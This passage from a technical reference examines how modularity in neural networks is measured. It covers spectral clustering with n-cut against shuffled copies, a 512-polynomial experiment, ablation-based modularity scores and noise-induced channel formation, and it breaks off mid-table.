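The result also depends on $k$, the number of groups. For pruned MLPs trained on digits and clothing, Filan and colleagues repeated the clustering with 2, 4, 7 and 10 groups and compared each network with 320 shuffled copies. With 4, 7 or 10 groups, at least seven of the ten networks in every condition were more clusterable than all their copies, but with two groups, none of the 40 networks was. The trained networks' average n-cuts for two groups were between 0.31 and 0.33, within 0.01 of their copies' averages. Filan and colleagues conclude that their results probably hold for any number of groups that isn't too small.

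They don't explain the result for two groups, but the best split may run across the network's depth, with the early layers in one group and the later layers in the other. Such a split cuts the weights between one pair of adjacent layers. Shuffling weights within a layer doesn't change their total, so every shuffled copy would get the same score for this split. The numbers are consistent with this explanation. These networks had 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 256 neurons and 10 outputs. If pruning left every layer with the same fraction of its weights, and the remaining weights had the same average size in every layer, then grouping the inputs with the first hidden layer would give an n-cut of 0.34.

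With 12 groups, some clusters may still group neurons by their depth in the network. Such clusters would lower the n-cut even without any division of labour within a layer. This is a reason to be cautious about absolute clusterability and to compare it with the clusterability of shuffled copies.

### What the shuffled copies control for

For most of their MLPs, Filan and colleagues clustered 50 shuffled copies of each trained network the same way as the original. They report a p-value based on how many copies had an n-cut at least as low as the original's. The usual estimate adds one to both that count and the number of copies, so the smallest possible p-value is $1/51$, or just under 0.02.

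Many networks reach this minimum p-value, so the paper also reports how many standard deviations separate each network from the average of its copies. Among the pruned networks trained on digits, those without a regulariser averaged 8.88, against 9.18 for their copies, and those with dropout averaged 8.35, against 9.25. All ten networks had the smallest possible p-value, but the gap was about 10 standard deviations without a regulariser and about 23 with dropout.

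Shuffling keeps the number of zero weights in each layer and the sizes of the rest. This matters because any unevenness in the weights makes some divisions of the network score better than others, and the weights in a pruned layer are very uneven. If a network scores as more modular than its shuffled copies, its weights must be arranged in a way that chance rarely produces.

Filan and colleagues made a second set of copies in which they shuffled only the non-zero weights. This kept the connections that survived pruning in place but changed their strengths. These copies were more clusterable than the fully shuffled ones but less clusterable than the trained networks, so both the pattern of surviving connections and their strengths contribute to clusterability.

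There are several things that shuffling does not control for. It spreads strong weights evenly over the neurons of a layer, whereas training may concentrate them on a few. A common alternative score, the modularity $Q$, uses a baseline that takes account of this. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), a paper on interpreting reinforcement-learning networks, defines it as

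$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij}-\frac{d_i d_j}{2m}\right)\delta_{ij},$$

where $m$ is the total strength of all the lines and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if neurons $i$ and $j$ are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The subtracted term is the strength expected if each neuron kept its degree but connected at random. For the example with six neurons, $Q$ is 0.4 with separate channels and 0 with all weights at 0.5. But this baseline has its own flaw when applied to an MLP, because it expects connections between neurons in the same layer, where none can exist. Rescaling affects it too, and lowers the 0.4 to about 0.22.

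A network can also fail the comparison with its shuffled copies because the copies are degenerate. Pruned networks trained on digits with L1 had an average n-cut of 10.1, while their shuffled copies averaged 2.7 without being modular in any useful sense. This is probably because L1 leaves so few sizeable weights that shuffling them cuts small groups of neurons off from the rest, the same fault that produced the near-zero scores.

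Finally, the shuffled copies no longer perform the task, so a lower n-cut than theirs does not show what the groups compute. In the example with six neurons, 6 of the 36 possible arrangements of the weights have an n-cut of 0.2. In two of those six, one group contains both inputs and one hidden neuron, and the other contains both outputs and the other hidden neuron, so the groups do not correspond to two separate channels.

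### Grouping neurons by their activity

Activity gives a more direct view of what neurons do. Hod and colleagues also ran spectral clustering on a second graph, where the strength of each line is the squared rank correlation between two neurons' activity across many inputs. This graph can connect neurons in the same layer or in any two layers. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) computes the modularity of recurrent networks from activity correlations to describe functional organisation, and separately from weights to describe structural organisation.

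But correlation is only one way to decide that two neurons do similar things. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, distinguish upstream measures, which compare how neurons respond to inputs, from downstream measures, which compare how neurons affect outputs. They used two of each:

- The first upstream measure is the covariance of two neurons' activity across inputs.
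- The second upstream measure asks whether both neurons are sensitive to small changes in the same inputs.
- The first downstream measure asks whether small changes in the two neurons move the same outputs.
- The second downstream measure asks whether one neuron's effect on the loss depends on the activity of the other (formally, it uses the second derivative of the loss with respect to both).

Computing each measure with and without normalisation gave eight versions. For each version, a search for the grouping with the highest $Q$ was run on each of 249 MLPs trained on handwritten digits with various amounts of L1 regularisation, L2 regularisation and dropout.

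Lange and colleagues found that upstream measures mostly grouped neurons similarly, as did downstream measures, but the two families' groupings had little in common. They had expected all the measures to give similar results. The difference between the families was also present in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly.

A version of the polynomial task shows how much the two families can differ. Suppose the last hidden layer has eight neurons that can take negative values, each carrying one non-constant monomial. With independent, normally distributed inputs, two monomials are correlated only if their powers of $x$ are both odd or both even, and the same holds for their powers of $y$. Grouping by correlation therefore gives four groups: $\{x, xy^2\}$, $\{y, x^2y\}$, $\{x^2, y^2, x^2y^2\}$ and $\{xy\}$. The resulting $Q$ is about 0.64, which looks like strong modularity.

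The downstream measures find no groups, even though the layer keeps its monomials perfectly separate. Each monomial contributes to 256 outputs, and each pair of monomials contributes together to 128, so every pair of neurons has a normalised similarity of 0.5. No grouping is better than putting all eight neurons together, and $Q$ is 0. The other family of measures does find groups, but they don't match the monomials.

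$Q$ can also be high because neurons are redundant. Lange and colleagues predicted that dropout would lower $Q$ by spreading functions over many neurons, but it raised $Q$ more than L1 or L2 did. The number of clusters hardly changed, but the neurons within each cluster became near-copies of one another, perhaps because a copy could replace a neuron that dropout silenced. Lange and colleagues suggest that this may also explain why dropout makes weights more clusterable in the experiments of Filan and colleagues. If so, part of the large gap in clusterability between dropout networks and their shuffled copies reflects redundancy rather than a division of labour.

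Activity can also carry information that the network doesn't need. Saha and colleagues trained ten recurrent networks on a task in which noisy evidence about motion and colour arrives at the same time, and a signal indicates which of the two to report. In each network's activity, one direction predicted the strength of the motion evidence with an average $R^2$ of 0.77, and another predicted colour about equally well. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. To establish that a computation depends on some part of the activity, a researcher has to remove that part and measure how much performance falls.

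### Modules in directions between neurons

Saha and colleagues build their definition of modularity around this kind of removal. Let $h$ be the activity of a layer with $D$ neurons. They look for a $D\times D$ matrix $T$ that splits the activity into three blocks of coordinates,

$$Th=(z_A,\;z_B,\;z_{\text{rest}}),$$

where $z_A$ should support task A, $z_B$ should support task B, and the last block holds everything else. The restrictions on $T$ define three levels of modularity:

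- **Unit modularity** allows $T$ only to reorder the neurons, so each task needs its own set of neurons.
- **Orthogonal modularity** allows $T$ to rotate the axes, which preserves all lengths and angles.
- **Linear modularity** allows $T$ to be any invertible matrix with a limited condition number, which is the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. Such a map can pull apart directions that lie close together.

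Every reordering is orthogonal, and every orthogonal map is invertible, so each level includes the one before it. For the recurrent networks, $T$ is fitted together with two linear readouts. One must produce task A's correct outputs from $z_A$ alone, and the other must produce task B's from $z_B$ alone. The test runs the network on new trials. At every time step, it computes $Th$, sets one block to zero, converts back with $T^{-1}$, and lets the network continue.

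Their score, the double dissociation index, combines four drops in accuracy. Let $s_A$ be the drop on task A when they remove $z_A$, and let $c_A$ be the drop on task A when they remove $z_B$. Define $s_B$ and $c_B$ in the same way. Then

$$\text{DDI}=\max\big(\min(s_A,s_B)-\max(c_A,c_B),\;0\big).$$

The score is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops. In the motion and colour networks, accuracy was 87.2% on both tasks before any removal. Removing the motion block cut accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Removing the colour block cut accuracy to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. These averages give a score of $0.314-0.036=0.278$.

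The score should be compared with a maximum of about 0.37, because guessing gives 50% on this task and a higher score would require the damage to make the network worse than chance. Removing the third block lowered accuracy to about 72% on both tasks, so the two computations also depend on some of the same activity.

The tanh scores in the first section come from other recurrent networks, each trained on 11 cognitive tasks. The scores are based on two tasks, one that requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and one that requires reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Guessing is right about 20% of the time on these tasks, and the intact networks were right more than 95% of the time, so the highest possible score is between 0.75 and 0.8. Saha and colleagues also trained networks with softplus, a smooth relative of the ReLU.

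| Level | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh networks scored 0.00 even though about 30% of their neurons varied much more during one task than during the other. Removing those neurons also damaged the other task, and this unintended damage outweighed the intended damage. A learned search for a better assignment of neurons raised the score only to 0.08. In the motion and colour networks, even a rotation gave scores near zero, and only a general linear map separated the tasks.

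The softplus column shows that the fitting process doesn't always find the best map. Every orthogonal map is also linear, so the best linear score can't be lower than the best orthogonal one, yet the reported scores fall from 0.73 for orthogonal maps to 0.70 for linear maps. The process also chooses among candidate maps using a proxy score that counts the intended damage but not the side effects. A low score may therefore mean that the search failed.

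### Could the fitting create the separation?

A high score raises the opposite concern, that the map might produce a separation that has little to do with how the network works. These layers have 256 neurons, so a general linear map has 65,536 adjustable numbers, and it can stretch space as well as rotate it. For example, a map that stretches one axis about 23 times as much as another can make two directions only 5 degrees apart perpendicular.

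Besides testing on new trials, Saha and colleagues ran several checks on whether the map's flexibility alone could separate tasks. If it could, tasks that share computations, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them, should separate too. They applied the same method to pairs of such tasks in the networks trained on 11 tasks, and the highest score for any pair was 0.05, even with the most favourable settings.

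In the motion and colour networks, replacing each fitted map with 100 random maps that stretched space by the same amounts in different directions lowered the average score from 0.261 to 0.0009. Shuffling the correct answers before fitting gave an average of 0.010. No random map or shuffled fit matched the score of the fitted map for the same network.

These checks make it unlikely that the method finds modules everywhere. The tanh scores of 0.37 and 0.47 are less fully supported, because Saha and colleagues ran the random maps and the shuffled answers only on the motion and colour networks. The evidence for the tanh networks comes from the new trials and from the pairs that failed to separate. Setting a block to zero may also push a network into states it never reaches in normal use, so some of the damage could come from the unfamiliar state rather than the loss of a computation.

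In polynomial regression, however, a general linear map can always separate the monomials in the last hidden layer. The outputs of an accurate network determine the monomials linearly, so some invertible linear map gives each non-constant monomial its own coordinate in that layer, however the layer mixes them. Setting the coordinate for $x^2$ to zero and converting back removes $x^2$ from every output that needs it and leaves the other monomials intact. Linear modularity in the last hidden layer is therefore no evidence that training produced modules, unless the map needs an extreme condition number.

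Earlier layers offer a fairer test because the altered activity passes through at least one more nonlinearity before it reaches the outputs, so accuracy alone doesn't guarantee that removing one direction will spare the other monomials. The recurrent networks are closer to this case because the altered activity passes through the nonlinearity again at every time step and both tasks use the same outputs.

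## The 512-polynomial experiment

Filan and colleagues clustered the neurons of each network they trained on 512 polynomials into 12 groups by weight, did the same for 50 shuffled copies, and compared the n-cuts. They used no other kind of measure, such as silencing parts of a network or examining its neurons' activity, so the experiment can show whether the weights fall into groups but not what the groups compute. The percentages, gaps and estimates below that go beyond the published figures are this reference's own calculations.

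### How they trained the networks

The polynomial networks have the same four hidden layers of 256 neurons as the paper's image classifiers, but 2 inputs instead of 784 and 512 outputs instead of 10. Filan and colleagues trained them to minimise the mean squared error with the Adam training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. They used the usual learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 examples. The appendix does not give the number of training examples.

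As in the image networks, pruning every ten training steps raised the share of zeroed weights from 50% to 90%. The schedule followed a cubic curve, so most of the pruning happened early. Halfway through, about 85% of the weights were zero.

Filan and colleagues trained five networks with no regulariser, five with L1 and five with L2. They measured each of the 15 networks before and after pruning, which gives 30 measurements. They left out dropout because it seemed to harm performance. They set the strength of both penalties to $5\times10^{-5}$ for images and do not list a separate value for polynomials.

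Each network has 328,192 weights, of which 40% are in the output layer and only 512 are in the first layer, where $x$ and $y$ enter. If pruning removes about 90% of the weights in every layer, about 51 of those 512 remain. At most about 51 neurons in the first hidden layer then receive any input, and the rest output constants. A neuron that keeps only one of its two input weights responds to $x$ or $y$, but not both. Pruning might therefore push the first layer towards handling $x$ and $y$ separately, whatever the task is. The shuffled copies have just as few weights in their first layer, so comparing a network with its copies partly corrects for this.

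### The results

The table gives the averages for each condition. The figure after ± is the typical standard deviation among one network's shuffled copies. The last column is the test loss divided by 13.5, the average variance of the labels.

| Regulariser | Pruned | N-cut | N-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies | Training loss | Test loss | Test loss / label variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
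| None | No | 9.808 | 10.187 ± 0.013 | 5 of 5 | 0.078 | 0.046 | 0.3% |
| None | Yes | 8.009 | 9.301 ± 0.032 | 5 of 5 | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.2% |
| L1 | No | 9.210 | 9.278 ± 0.031 | 3 of 5 | 0.350 | 0.319 | 2.4% |
| L1 | Yes | 6.665 | 8.468 ± 0.059 | 5 of 5 | 0.211 | 0.192 | 1.4% |
| L2 | No | 8.115 | 9.867 ± 0.012 | 5 of 5 | 0.175 | 0.140 | 1.0% |
| L2 | Yes | 8.438 | 9.800 ± 0.067 | 5 of 5 | 0.101 | 0.078 | 0.6% |

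In 28 of the 30 measurements, the network was more clusterable than all 50 of its shuffled copies. The two exceptions were networks trained with L1 and not yet pruned. The finding that these networks are relatively clusterable is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

The networks also learned the task well. Without a regulariser, the test losses ranged from 0.005 to 0.16. The network with the 0.16 loss must have been unpruned, because the losses of the five pruned networks add up to 0.12. That means the other four unpruned networks averaged less than 0.02.

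The higher losses under L1 and L2 are harder to interpret because they may include the regularization penalty. Keras, the software library that Filan and colleagues used, normally includes it in the reported loss, and they do not say whether they removed it. The penalty could account for most of the reported loss. With a strength of $5\times10^{-5}$, a pruned network whose 33,000 or so remaining weights had an average size of 0.12 would have an L1 penalty of about 0.2 even if its predictions were perfect. The percentages for L1 and L2 are therefore best read as upper limits on the prediction error. If the losses contain no penalty, the unpruned L1 networks are a borderline case, because their average loss of 0.319 is only just below the 0.33 that a network would have if it left out $x$ or $y$.

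### The size of the effect

With an n-cut of 8.009 over 12 groups, about two thirds of a typical group's connection weight leads to other groups, so the groups are far from independent.

Still, more of the weight stays inside the groups than chance would produce. Dividing the neurons into 12 groups of equal volume without looking at the weights would keep about 8% inside. The clustering algorithm searches for favourable divisions, so it keeps 22% inside even in the shuffled copies. In the trained networks it keeps 33% inside, and this difference of 11 percentage points is the effect to explain.

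For pruned networks trained on handwritten digits, the corresponding figures are 26% and 23%. The n-cut gap between the trained networks and their copies is about four times as large for polynomials (1.29) as for digits (0.30, from 8.880 against 9.183). However, the networks also differ in shape. The output layer has 40% of the weights in a polynomial network but less than 1% in a digit network, so polynomial networks have much more room for structure near the outputs.

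Another experiment in the paper shows that a network can be clusterable even when its groups are chosen without regard to its task. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random before training. They multiplied the starting weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, then trained as usual. After pruning, the networks trained on digits had an average n-cut of 5.75, against 9.20 for their shuffled copies, and a test accuracy of 98.3%, against 98.4% for ordinary pruned networks. Their groups were much more distinct than those in the polynomial networks, even though they came from random tags. Training may have given the groups separate functions later.

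### Pruning and regularisation

Filan and colleagues write that "pruning enhances clusterability as usual" in the polynomial experiment, which is true without a regulariser and with L1, but not with L2. With L2, pruning raised the average n-cut from 8.115 to 8.438, so the networks became less clusterable in absolute terms. The gap between them and their shuffled copies also shrank, from 1.75 to 1.36.

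The same effect was larger in some of the paper's convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters across them. In the small ones trained on digits with L2, pruning raised the average n-cut from 8.05 to 10.75. All five networks were more clusterable than every one of their copies before pruning, and none were afterwards.

One possible explanation is that L2 leaves a few small groups of neurons almost cut off from the rest of the network, which lowers the n-cut. Pruning could then remove their last connections. The graph excludes neurons with no connections, so these groups would drop out of it and the n-cut would rise, even though most of the network had hardly changed. Filan and colleagues saw nearly disconnected groups in some of their image networks with L2, but they do not say whether the polynomial networks had any.

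L1 also had different effects on the two tasks. On digits, where the shuffled copies split into fragments, none of the five pruned L1 networks was more clusterable than its copies. On polynomials, all five were more clusterable than all of their copies, and they had the lowest n-cut of any condition, 6.665.

The likely reason is that a penalty of the same strength has less influence on the polynomial network, whose task loss is larger. A polynomial network that always outputs the mean has a loss of 13.5, while a digit classifier that gives every class the same probability has a loss of only 2.3. Accurate polynomial predictions also require sizeable weights into 510 of the 512 outputs, so the shuffled copies are less likely to break into fragments. The digit results alone would have wrongly suggested that L1 removes relative clusterability.

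### Comparison with other tasks

Filan and colleagues hypothesised that clusterability comes from different parts of a network computing different things. If so, tasks with separable parts should produce larger gaps between networks and their shuffled copies than tasks without separable parts. The table compares pruned networks from several of the paper's experiments. For the noise and single-digit tasks, it uses the networks trained without dropout or a regulariser.

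| Task | N-cut | N-cut of shuffled copies | Gap | Networks below all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise images, labels not learned | 9.336 | 9.326 | −0.01 | 0 of 10 |
| Noise images, labels memorised | 8.746 | 9.154 | 0.41 | 10 of 10 |
| Single digits | 8.880 | 9.183 | 0.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Two digits of the same class | 8.923 | 9.036 | 0.11 | 3 of 5 |
| Two digits, sum modulo 10 | 8.460 | 9.181 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
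| Two clothing items of the same class | 8.447 | 8.800 | 0.35 | 4 of 5 |
| Two clothing items, sum modulo 10 | 8.637 | 9.046 | 0.41 | 5 of 5 |
| 512 polynomials, no regulariser | 8.009 | 9.301 | 1.29 | 5 of 5 |

The paired-digit results fit the hypothesis well. The gap for sums is more than six times as large as the gap for pairs of the same digit, where either half alone gives the answer. For clothing, the two gaps are nearly the same.

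The sums are also harder to learn than the matching tasks. Test accuracy was 94% for summing digits and 99.5% for matching them, while the corresponding clothing tasks reached 72% and 95%. Some of the difference in clusterability may therefore come from difficulty rather than separable parts. The effect also didn't clearly carry over to convolutional networks. Filan and colleagues gave these networks the two images as separate channels, like the colour channels of a photograph. Networks trained on sums had somewhat lower n-cuts, but after pruning, none of the 20 networks trained on sums or matching pairs was more clusterable than all of its copies.

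The noise experiments are a more serious problem for the hypothesis. Networks that could not learn the random labels of 60,000 images were no more clusterable than their copies, and training for 1,000 passes instead of 20 made no difference. Networks that memorised a set of 3,000 images were more clusterable than their copies, and the margin was wider than for networks trained on real digits.

More training can't explain this, because the networks that memorised the labels received only about a quarter as many weight updates as those in the original 60,000-image experiment. Filan and colleagues conclude that clusterability is a by-product of learning or memorisation. A network can therefore be relatively clusterable even when it is trained on random labels, which have no parts to separate, so relative clusterability in the polynomial networks is not by itself evidence of parts that match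 monomials.

The polynomial gap is three times the memorisation gap, so learning alone probably doesn't explain all of it. The monomials might explain the rest, but so might the large output layer, the switch from classification to regression, or the way the 512 labels overlap.

### What the appendix leaves out

Filan and colleagues do not report which neurons belong to which group, or whether any group corresponds to a monomial. A close match is unlikely because they use 12 groups and the task has only eight non-constant monomials. Even if a network had eight cleanly separated parts, clustering it into 12 groups would split some of them. The paper tests other numbers of groups for images, but not for polynomials.

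The paper also reports no ablation test, in which researchers silence part of a network to see what it does. The polynomial task makes this test unusually easy, because nine of the 512 outputs are the individual monomials. A researcher could silence the hidden neurons in one group and check which of the eight non-constant monomials went wrong. If silencing one group ruined $x^2y$ and $x^2y^2$ but left the rest intact, and silencing another had a different effect, the groups would have distinct functions. If silencing any group damaged every monomial, the groups would still be real features of the weights, but they would not divide the work by monomial.

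In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) argues that modularity requires both structural separation and functional specialisation. The polynomial experiment addresses only structural separation. The later ablation tests in his thesis use image networks.

A baseline n-cut for an untrained network of the same shape is also missing. The range for untrained image networks, 10.2 to 10.4, may not apply to a network with 2 inputs and 512 outputs. The missing baseline is needed to tell how much training lowered the n-cut, but not for the comparison with shuffled copies.

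Finally, the experiment lacks a control task that keeps the pattern of 512 overlapping labels but replaces the monomials with something else. This may be the most important omission, because overlapping labels could produce groups on their own.

### How overlapping labels could produce groups

The outputs $x^2y^2+x$ and $x^2y^2+x+1$ differ only by a constant, which the output biases can supply, so the same incoming weights work for both. All 512 outputs can be paired this way. More generally, two outputs that share most of their monomials can use similar incoming weights. This is true whether the last hidden layer keeps the monomials separate or mixes them, because either way the weights for a sum can be the sum of the weights for its terms.

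Shuffling the output layer destroys these similarities. In the trained network, the clustering algorithm may group similar outputs with the hidden neurons that feed them most strongly. The shuffled copies have no similar outputs, so their n-cuts may be higher even if the trained network's earlier layers are completely entangled.

A simplified example shows that the effect can be large enough to matter. Suppose the last hidden layer has 32 neurons for each of eight functions, and each output connects with equal weights to all the neurons for the functions in its sum. Looking at this layer alone, make eight groups, each containing one function's neurons and about 64 of the outputs that use it. About 25% of each group's weight then stays inside the group. In a shuffled copy of the layer, no division into eight groups can keep more than about 22% inside on average. (This limit comes from the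 eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, whose sum sets a minimum for the n-cut.)

The example works for any eight functions, including sine waves or mixtures of several monomials, and does not require the earlier layers to compute them separately. The calculation is inconclusive for a layer that has lost 90% of its weights, because sparse random connections form better groups by chance, and the limit for the shuffled copies rises to about 40%. Overlapping labels could therefore explain some of the relative clusterability before pruning, but it is unclear how much they contribute afterwards.

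Three experiments could settle this:

- A researcher could keep the 512 sums but replace the monomials with eight functions that have no common factors or intermediate steps. If the gap stayed at about 1.3, the monomials would not be its source.
- Training on eight outputs, one for each non-constant monomial, would remove the overlap and keep the arithmetic.
- Leaving the outputs out of the graph would show whether the hidden layers are clusterable on their own. This would need no new training, and Filan and colleagues already do it for convolutional networks, where they cluster only the hidden channels.

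### Later evidence

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the polynomial experiment, or any of these controls. Filan's thesis moves the experiment from the appendix to the main text, but its overview describes the paper's comparisons between datasets as exploratory, with "ambiguous results that are not predicted by any simple theory", which is a fair description of the table of gaps above.

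More recent work has been less optimistic about finding modules in ordinary networks. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divide the neurons on both sides of a layer into clusters and measure the share of squared weight that stays inside them:

$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\text{ in the same cluster}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}.$$

A random division into $k$ equal clusters scores $1/k$ on average. Spectral clustering with two clusters scored only 0.6 on a network trained on small photographs, compared with 0.5 for a random division. Pythia-70m, a small language model, also scored 0.60 with two clusters, but 0.24 with four, slightly below the 0.25 expected by chance. Golechha and colleagues describe such clusters as highly enmeshed.

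This does not contradict the polynomial results. A network can be more clusterable than its shuffled copies while most of its weight still crosses between groups, as in the polynomial networks. The measures also differ. Grouping neurons by depth can lower the n-cut, but Golechha and colleagues measure one layer at a time, and putting all of that layer's input neurons in one cluster and all of its output neurons in the other would score zero.

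Since training did not produce clear clusters on its own, the researchers trained networks to have them. They divided the neurons arbitrarily into equal blocks and added a term to the loss that rewards keeping weight inside the blocks. A small transformer, the type of network used in language models, learned modular addition perfectly even with all its components fully separated into blocks. Its internal representation of the numbers suggested that it used the same algorithm as an ordinary transformer, so at least in this case, the separation of the weights revealed little about the algorithm.

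Separation did not make the blocks more specialised either. In the separated network trained on photographs, one block was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but Golechha and colleagues found that blocks of neurons in an ordinary network also specialised in particular classes. The clearest benefit of separation was that the network used fewer weights for each class. After the researchers removed every connection that a class did not need, the ordinary network had on average 61% more weights left than the separated one.

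## Tasks in which each output depends on one input

The 512 polynomials overlap so much that their shared terms could produce clusters by themselves. Qian and colleagues avoid this problem with a target whose outputs share nothing. Their networks have four inputs and four outputs, and each output depends only on its own input:

$$y_i=f_i(x_i),\qquad i=1,\dots,4.$$

A task in which each output depends on one input is separable. A network can solve it with four unconnected channels, which a researcher can look for by counting separate blocks in the weights. The worked examples, table of costs and tests of the theory below are this reference's own calculations.

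### The task and the noise

The four functions are randomly generated curves, not polynomials, although $x_i^2$ would be a valid choice for any of them. Qian and colleagues draw each input independently from a uniform distribution between $-2$ and 2. They train an MLP with three hidden layers of 32 leaky-ReLU neurons to minimise the mean squared error.

Studies using these tasks mainly vary the noise inside the network, an idea taken from simulated evolution. In *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2023) evolved Boolean networks, in which each node is 0 or 1 and updates according to a small truth table. One task was to compute two unrelated ANDs (an AND is true only when both of its inputs are). When random errors flipped about 1% of the nodes at each step, evolution produced two completely separate modules. Without the errors,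 the evolved networks looked like random graphs. McCourt and colleagues suggest that noise penalises connections because errors can spread through them.

In the regression networks, the noise is a random number added to each hidden neuron's activity $h$. It has a mean of zero and a variance of

$$\langle\eta^2\rangle=\sigma^2|h|^\alpha,$$

with $\sigma=0.1$ in the main experiments. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the noise grows with activity. With $\alpha=0$ the noise is additive, which means that it is equally large for quiet and active neurons. With $\alpha=1$ it resembles the firing of some real neurons, whose variance is proportional to their average rate, as in a Poisson process. With $\alpha=2$ it is multiplicative, so its standard deviation is always 10% of the activity. For a neuron with an activity of 4, the standard deviation is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 in the three cases.

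### Counting channels with the eigengap

Qian and colleagues cluster the neurons of one layer at a time, according to where their inputs come from. They take the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights and scale them so that their squares sum to 1:

$$\tilde W_{ij}=\frac{|W_{ij}|}{\sqrt{\sum_k W_{ik}^2}}.$$

The product $S=\tilde W\tilde W^\top$ then contains the cosine similarity of every pair of neurons. It is 1 for two neurons that draw on the same sources in the same proportions, and 0 for two neurons with no source in common. With $D$ as the diagonal matrix of the row sums of $S$, the Laplacian is

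$$L=I-D^{-1}S.$$

This is the same kind of matrix as in the spectral clustering of whole networks, but its connections are similarities between neurons in a layer. Each disconnected group again adds one zero eigenvalue, as *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) proves, so a layer of 32 neurons with four perfect channels has four zero eigenvalues. If the neurons within each channel have identical sources, the other 28 eigenvalues are 1. Qian and colleagues determine the number of modules from the position of the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues (the eigengap), so they look for a large gap after the fourth eigenvalue.

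A two-neuron example shows how mixing changes the eigenvalues. If the neurons' incoming weights are $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$, their cosine similarity is 0.22 and the second eigenvalue is 0.36. This eigenvalue would be 0 if each neuron had a single source of its own, and 1 if all four weights were equal.

In the first layer, 28 of the 32 eigenvalues are exactly 1 whatever the network has learned, because each neuron has only four inputs. The gap after the fourth eigenvalue therefore depends only on how close that eigenvalue is to 0. With random, normally distributed weights, the second, third and fourth eigenvalues are all around 0.87, so the gap is only about 0.1.

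This measure avoids some problems of the n-cut. It can't group neurons by depth, because it compares only neurons in the same layer. Rescaling a neuron's incoming weights doesn't change that neuron's similarities, though it still affects the next layer, where the neuron is a source. However, because the measure takes absolute values, it can't distinguish a neuron computing $x_1+x_2$ from one computing $x_1-x_2$.

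### Which kinds of noise produce channels

Networks trained with no noise or with additive noise mixed the inputs. With Poisson or multiplicative noise, the weights formed four blocks, and the largest eigengap came after the fourth eigenvalue. Qian and colleagues show example networks for this comparison but don't say how often each pattern appeared across repeated runs.

In small networks trained with multiplicative noise, increasing the noise strength $\sigma$ produced clearer modules, shown by a larger gap after the fourth eigenvalue. It also increased the test error, even though the noise was switched off for testing. A value of $\sigma=0.1$ was reported to be near the balance point between the two effects.

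### The noise as an added loss

To see why the type of noise matters, consider a network with one hidden layer, whose output is $W(h+\eta)+b$. The noise shifts the output by $W\eta$. Because the noise has a mean of zero, it doesn't bias the prediction, so the expected squared error rises by exactly the expected size of $\lVert W\eta\rVert^2$. The noise in different neurons is independent, so the cross terms vanish too, and the added loss is

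$$\Delta L=\sigma^2\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2\,|h_j|^\alpha,$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight from hidden neuron $j$ to output $i$. A neuron adds to the loss in proportion to its squared outgoing weights and, unless $\alpha=0$, in proportion to a power of its activity.

With $\alpha=0$, the added loss doesn't depend on activity and equals $\sigma^2\sum W_{ij}^2$, an L2 penalty on the output weights. Rotating the axes of the hidden layer leaves this sum unchanged, so the penalty gives no advantage to unmixed channels. For example, the network from the first section copies two inputs through their sum and difference. If it is scaled so that every weight is $1/\sqrt2$ in size, its squared output weights sum to 2, the same as in a network that copies each input through its own neuron with weights of 1.

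This equivalence to L2 is exact only for a single hidden layer. In *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) show that in deeper networks trained with squared error, additive noise mainly penalizes how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in each noisy layer. For the last hidden layer, that response is just the output weights, so the penalty is again L2. For earlier layers, it also depends on the weights in later layers and on which neurons are active. The argument from rotation therefore doesn't fully cover the three-layer networks in which Qian and colleagues tested additive noise.

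ReLU networks can also reduce the effect of some kinds of noise by rescaling their weights and biases, which doesn't change the function they compute. If a neuron's incoming weights and bias grow tenfold and its outgoing weights shrink tenfold, its contribution to the loss added by noise falls by a factor of 100 for additive noise and 10 for Poisson noise, but doesn't change for multiplicative noise. A Boolean network can't do this because its nodes can only be 0 or 1, which may help to explain why errors of a fixed size were enough to produce modules there. It can't be the whole explanation, since an L2 penalty on every layer prevents ReLU networks from reducing noise this way and did not produce modules either.

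For deeper networks, Qian and colleagues turn the formula into a regulariser by adding up the error that each layer's noise would cause in the next layer's inputs:

$$L_{WA}=\sum_\ell\sum_{i,j}\big[W_\ell\big]_{ij}^2\,\big|[h_\ell]_j\big|^\alpha.$$

They call this the weighted-activity regulariser. It ignores how noise travels through later layers, but it produced modular networks without any noise during training, for both $\alpha=1$ and $\alpha=2$. With $\alpha=2$, a network can reduce every term except the last layer's by shrinking the activity of every hidden layer and enlarging the output weights to compensate. This rescaling would not reduce the effect of real multiplicative noise. The blocks still formed, so the networks apparently did little of it during training.

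### Why mixing can cost more

The added loss has no term that explicitly favors separate channels, so mixing must raise it in some other way. The table compares two ways of passing two signals, each uniform between $-1$ and 1, through a hidden layer. Either each neuron carries one signal, or the neurons carry the signals' sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$. The table gives the average added loss divided by $\sigma^2$.

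| Hidden neurons | Noise | Separate | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Additive | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Linear | Poisson | 1.00 | 0.94 |
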